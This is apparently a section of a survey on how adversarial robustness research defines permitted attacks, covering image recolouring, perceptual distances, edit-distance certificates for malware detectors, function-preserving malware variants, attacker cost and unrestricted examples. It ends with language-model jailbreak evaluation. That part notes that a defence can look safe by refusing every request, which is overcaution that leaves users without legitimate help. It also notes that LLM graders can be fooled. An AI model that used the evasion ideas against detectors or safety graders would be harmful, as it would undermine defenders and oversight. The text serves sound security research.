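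Jurečková and colleagues report "near-total immunity" against the same program that had produced the training variants. They ran the program against the finished detector, so it could adapt its attacks, and used files that neither the program nor the detector had been trained on. This test is stricter than replaying old variants, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform against a different program, or against the same one with other alterations available.

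Tong's results give reason to expect the Windows detectors to do poorly against other attacks. The versions of Hidost that Tong's group hardened on evolved files withstood the evolutionary search on 96% and 98% of new seeds, about as well as the alternating detectors did here, but failed completely against an attack that chose its changes differently. The Windows detectors might do better, since each had learned from several hundred variants, but they were not tested against any other attacker.

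The test sets are also small. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 harmless files in total, and the percentages are consistent with testing on about 50 malicious files, so the 1.89% for Strab is probably one file out of 53. Even if none of 50 attempts evades detection, the true evasion rate could be almost 6%. With a similar number of harmless files, the test could easily miss an increase in false alarms like the one from 0.07% to 1.89% that Chen and colleagues measured when they widened their guarantee.

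## Proposed replacements for the norm ball

Jurečková's group dropped ε, replaced the norm ball with the set of all alterations that preserve a file's behaviour, and trained detectors against that set. Other researchers have proposed several more replacements. Each must specify which inputs the attacker may use and who or what checks that an input qualifies. A computer can check whether an input is in the norm ball with one subtraction per pixel, but only some of the replacements are as easy to check.

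### One change for every pixel

An Lp limit lets the attacker change each pixel independently. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, restrict the attacker to a single function f that replaces every pixel value in the same way:

x′ = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)).

Such a function might make every red in a picture slightly lighter. To keep the result hard to notice, the function may not shift any colour by more than a limit ε, and it must shift similar colours in similar ways. The second condition discourages results such as a white car whose light parts turn green and dark parts purple. Because people notice a uniform change less, Laidlaw and Feizi let each colour channel shift by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 256-level scale, which is three times the usual L∞ limit.

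For the strip of four pixels (0, 1, 0, 0), this set includes the brightened version (0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1), since f turns 0 into 0.1 and 1 into 1.1. The set doesn't include the strip with the bright spot moved one place to the right, at any ε, because f would have to brighten one dark pixel and leave the other two dark. The limit is still needed because without it f could swap 0 and 1 and produce the negative.

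A program can check whether a recoloured image belongs to the allowed set, but the formula doesn't establish that people overlook the change. Laidlaw and Feizi relied on their own impression and an automatic measure of similarity, and a study with human viewers followed a year later. On CIFAR-10, recolouring cut an undefended network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Under the same attack, a network trained against L∞ changes was 50.6% accurate and one trained against recolouring was 45.8% accurate, so norm-ball training carried over well in this case.

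It failed when the attacker could also change individual pixels slightly and warp the image. Under all three kinds of change together, the L∞-trained network's accuracy was 2.2%, and training against the same combination gave only 3.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining two sets of changes produces images that belong to neither. For example, if an attacker may darken the whole image by up to 10% and also change each pixel by up to 0.03, two grey pixels at 0.8 can be darkened to 0.72 and then changed to 0.75 and 0.72. Both have now moved by more than 0.03, and no single function applied to every pixel can turn equal pixels into unequal ones. A defender who adds kinds of change to the allowed set one at a time therefore still misses their combinations.

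### A distance learned by a network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change that people can't see. Nobody can compute how different two images look to a person, so they used an approximation called LPIPS. It feeds both images to an image classifier and compares the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. With φ(x) for the scaled list of those outputs, an altered image qualifies if

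‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This is still a ball around an original image, but the distance applies to a network's features instead of pixels.

To test the approximation, the group showed people an ordinary image and an altered version, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". This is strong evidence that LPIPS reflects how noticeable an attack is on average, but the correlation is based on 21 averages and doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts people's answers for a single image. The automatic measures that Fazlija and colleagues tested matched people's judgments much less closely, but those people hadn't seen the original images.

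The group then trained classifiers with the formula from Mądry's group, using this ball as the set of permitted changes. They tested the classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against five other attacks: L∞ changes, L2 changes, changes to the image's compressed form, slight warping and recolouring. The fourth column of the table counts only images on which the classifier withstood all five.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under L∞ attack | Under all five attacks | Under the strongest perceptual attack |
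|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Against L∞ changes | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Against L2 changes | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against perceptual changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did much better than training with either norm against the five attacks combined, even though it used none of them. On CIFAR-10, one version of perceptual training reached 21.9% accuracy under four attacks, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained directly on those attacks, and took about a quarter of the time to train. A second version reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6% instead of 84.0%.

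The attacks were new to the classifier but not far outside what it had trained for. Laidlaw and colleagues say that Lp changes and warps lie almost entirely inside the perceptual set. Visible alterations that leave the label intact, such as a sticker on an object, can lie outside it, and the group deliberately left those to other researchers. The set is therefore a poor match for the attackers Gilmer's group described, who could usually make visible changes.

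The last column shows that the set is also hard to defend, since the best classifier fails on nearly every image when the attack uses the whole ball. LPIPS also depends on the kind of network that adversarial examples fool, so a small LPIPS distance doesn't prove that two images look alike. The group's study included images from its own perceptual attacks, which gives some reassurance about those images but not about images from a future attack designed to exploit LPIPS.

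### Counting edits to a file

Lp norms suit files badly because they compare lists of equal length, and inserting a single byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one position. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another. An altered file qualifies if its edit distance from the original is at most r. A program can check this exactly without running the file.

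The main attraction of randomized deletion is that it offers a provable guarantee of robustness. The method makes many copies of a file and deletes most of each copy at random, removing each byte with probability p. An ordinary classifier labels each shortened copy, and the most common label becomes the label for the file.

Suppose a share μ of the copies receives the label "malicious", and an attacker then makes r edits. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove every byte that the edits involve, and what remains is no different from a shortened copy of the original. The edits can therefore influence at most 1 − p^r of the votes, so the share of "malicious" votes on the altered file is at least

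μ − (1 − p^r).

While this stays at or above one half, the edits can't overturn the label. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

In the main experiment, on Windows programs, the deletion rate p was 0.995. At that rate, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 138 bytes. The median file had a radius of 137 bytes, so the limit comes almost entirely from the deletion rate rather than from split votes. Raising p to 0.999 increased the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.5% to 83.7%. An undefended classifier reached 98.9%. The method also estimates μ from 4,000 random copies, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

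The median radius is about 0.06% of a file's size, enough to cover the typical change in two published attacks that alter only a file's header. Typical changes in other published attacks range from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. The smallest average addition in the experiments by Demetrio's group was 356 kilobytes, about 2,600 times the median radius. Huang and colleagues say that some of these attacks arguably don't belong in a model based on edit distance.

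The defence still helped beyond the certified radius. In tests with no limit on the number of edits, four of six published attacks succeeded least often against the smoothed classifier. Huang's group also changed the vote threshold, which raised the median radius for malicious files to 582 bytes and lowered it to 1 byte for harmless files, with about the same error rates. This is a sensible exchange because attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious.

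Like a norm ball in feature space, an edit-distance ball contains inputs that no attacker would send, in this case files that no longer run.

### Preserved function without a distance

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues replace the limit on the size of a change with four conditions that an altered object must meet.

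| Condition | What checks it |
|---|---|
| The attacker has the means to make the change | A list of available alterations, fixed in advance |
| The object still does what it did before | Automated tests |
| It looks genuine to somebody who inspects it | Usually people |
| It survives routine processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code | Running that processing and comparing the result |

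No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the second condition means only that both programs pass the same tests. Evans's oracle definition includes a version of this condition but none of the others. The third condition resembles the one in Fazlija and colleagues' definition. Many attackers don't need to meet it; for example, nobody reads the code of most files that pass through a mail filter.

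The conditions make the set realistic but hard to compare across papers, because two groups that choose different tests or lists of alterations measure different things even if they attack the same detector.

Pierazzi and colleagues also worked out how evasion by real objects relates to evasion by lists of features. Let Ω be the feature changes that the rules permit. An attacker can evade the classifier with a real object only if some change δ in Ω would fool it. This is necessary but not sufficient, because real alterations have side effects. An attacker who wants the features to change by δ may have to add supporting material that changes them further, by η, so that the altered object z′ has

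φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η.

A sufficient condition is that the attacker can also make every change in Ω exactly, as someone editing the pixels of an image file can.

The necessary condition is useful to defenders because a proof that no change in Ω fools the classifier also covers every real file, provided Ω includes every change an attacker could make. Chen's group computed certificates of this kind for a few types of change to PDF files. Nobody has a complete description of Ω for all the changes that preserve a program's function.

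Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, a paper on training detectors with very few samples, puts the distance-free idea into one line. Let V(m) be all the variants of a malicious file m that still work. The variants that evade a detector D are

E(m, D) = { m′ in V(m) : D(m′) = benign }.

Rullo points out that this set may be empty, in which case every search fails. Even if it isn't empty, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every file, detector and search method.

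Both points are correct but need interpretation. An empty set is useful only if the detector has a low false alarm rate, since a detector that flags every file also produces an empty set. The second point rules out a deadline for finding an evasive variant, but given a reliable test of function, a program that tried every possible file in order of length would eventually find one if any existed.

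A defender therefore can't infer from a failed search that E is empty. For example, a monotonic PDF classifier resisted the original search, but Chen's group found that a redesigned search defeated it.

Rullo also notes that a malware family may keep its purpose while changing how it achieves it. A strict test of preserved function would exclude the new version from V(m), although the people it harms would see no difference. The coverage of a function-based definition therefore depends on how narrowly it defines the function.

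### Robustness as the attacker's cost

Another approach allows every working variant and asks how much the cheapest evasive one costs to make:

robustness of D on m = the lowest cost of any m′ in E(m, D).

An attack could require money, computing time or skilled labour. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance partly because it can reflect these requirements. When an attack makes one small edit after another, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the attacker has a reason to keep it low. The argument doesn't apply to bulk additions, where one easy step can make thousands of edits.

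From this point of view, a classifier is weak if it relies on features that are easy to change. Pierazzi and colleagues give the examples of fonts in PDF files and the choice between spaces and tabs in source code. They add that designers usually remove such features first when they improve a model, so an attack that depends on them may soon stop working.

Spreading a classifier's reliance over more features can make it harder to evade. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature in a file and flags totals above a threshold. If a file's total is 1 above the threshold, one change is enough when a single feature can shift the total by more than 1, but the attacker needs at least ten when no feature can shift it by more than 0.1. Sec-SVM, an Android malware detector, works on this principle. Ten changes can still take little effort if each is easy, particularly when a program makes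 them. Pierazzi's group evaded Sec-SVM with working programs that took a few minutes each to produce on average.

Monotonic classifiers make additions useless to the attacker, who then looks for the next cheapest kind of change.

Cost is probably the closest of these measures to what decides an attacker's behaviour, but it is hard to measure. An experiment shows the cost of one search, which is only an upper bound on the minimum cost of evasion. Costs also depend on scale, because an attacker can reuse a successful change on other files, as Xu and colleagues did, at almost no cost. Few of the papers that Apruzzese's group reviewed recorded any costs.

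### Any image with a clear label

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) removes every condition except that people must agree on the right answer. It proposes a contest between attackers and defenders on a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. An attacker could submit any image, including one drawn from scratch, but it would count only if several human judges agreed unanimously that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle.

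For each image, a defender's model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". With h(x) for the judges' unanimous label, an attack succeeded if

f(x) is not "abstain"  and  f(x) ≠ h(x).

A single successful attack would be enough to break a defence. Attackers would have full access to the model and its code, and the organisers would publish the attacks every week. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers.

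This is close to the error-region definition with no distance limit, under which any reachable error gives a classifier the worst possible score. Letting models abstain makes that standard easier to meet. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. A model could still win by recognising familiar-looking photographs and declining everything else. Such a model would be safe, which was the organisers' aim, but winning this way wouldn't show that it could recognise a bird in an unusual picture. The strategy also wouldn't be easy to carry out, since attacks designed to defeat methods of detecting unfamiliar images have beaten several of them.

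The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks to check that the task was possible. Two of the attacks stayed inside norm balls, and the third rotated and shifted images. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, lists the results. Each model could leave out a fifth of the images. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet classified 1.6% of images correctly under the L∞ attack and 4.0% under the L2 attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three attacks.

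In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying that result and preparing the full contest. The project's page continued to describe the contest as upcoming. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, the date still given in *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. One user eventually asked whether the organisers had abandoned the contest. The warm-up result provides little evidence about arbitrary images, because Brown and colleagues had expected defences to succeed by fitting the three known attacks.

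Human judgment also turned out to need more rules than the task of telling birds from bicycles suggests. The questions still open in Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* include what makes an image "valid and unambiguous" and when an object counts as "occluded". Most real tasks will need many more such definitions.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest that also dropped the distance limit. Its attackers had to start from an existing picture, which Brown's group had not required, and alter it while keeping it recognizable to people.

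### When there is no original to preserve

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks and defences have become harder to study as research has moved from image classifiers to language models. The right answer for an image classifier depends on the picture, so an attack must preserve the picture's content, which the norm ball roughly ensured. A language model should not produce harmful text in response to any input. There is no original label to preserve and no obvious centre for a ball, so researchers almost always let the attacker use any input.

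Rando and colleagues accept that robustness inside the norm ball was necessary but not sufficient. They value it because it let researchers compare methods by a number. Without a limit on how far the input can change, people disagree about which inputs count as attacks, since some inputs that lead to harmful text reveal no new weakness.

Grading the outcome is harder too. Whether a text is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and researchers usually ask another language model to decide. That model can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the grader can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful outputs that both miss. A defence can also look safe by refusing every request, so a fair test has to measure usefulness, and no standard test set is enough for that. Companies often change their models without announcing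 it, which makes results hard to repeat.

This is a good argument for an agreed and limited set of test inputs, but a weaker one for using distance to define that set. Much of the difficulty lies in judging the output, and limiting the distance from an original input doesn't determine whether a reply is harmful. Edit distance can be used for text, but it requires an original, and Huang's group point out that changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Rando's group also acknowledge that robustness to small Lp changes remains largely unsolved after a decade and that many published tests of defences lacked rigour. The precise target was useful because it made this failure visible, but it didn't lead to a solution.

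### Realism, measurement and proof

| Inputs allowed | Realism | Measurement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform recolourings of an original | One kind of change among many | A formula | None offered |
| Images at a small learned distance | Most changes people overlook, few visible ones | A network computes the distance | None offered |
| Files within a few byte edits | Header changes, but not bulk additions | Exact | Yes, with high probability, for small radii |
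| Objects that still function | Close to what malware authors need | One test run per object, and results depend on the tests | Only through a complete description of the possible features |
| Any working variant, judged by cost | Closest to attackers' decisions | Upper bounds only | Only for kinds of change that can never help |
| Any image with a clear label | No original needed, but ambiguous inputs are excluded | Several people per image | None, only a record of attacks survived |

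The last column depends largely on how membership in the set is checked. A proof has to cover every input in the set, so it needs a membership rule that can be expressed mathematically. Human judges and isolated machines check one input at a time. They can confirm that an attack succeeded, which is all an attacker or tester needs, but they can't guarantee robustness over the whole set, however many inputs they check.

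A proof doesn't require a small distance, however. Chen's group could certify files against insertions of any size because their rule restricted only the kind of change. Huang's certificate covers every kind of edit, but only a small number of edits at once.
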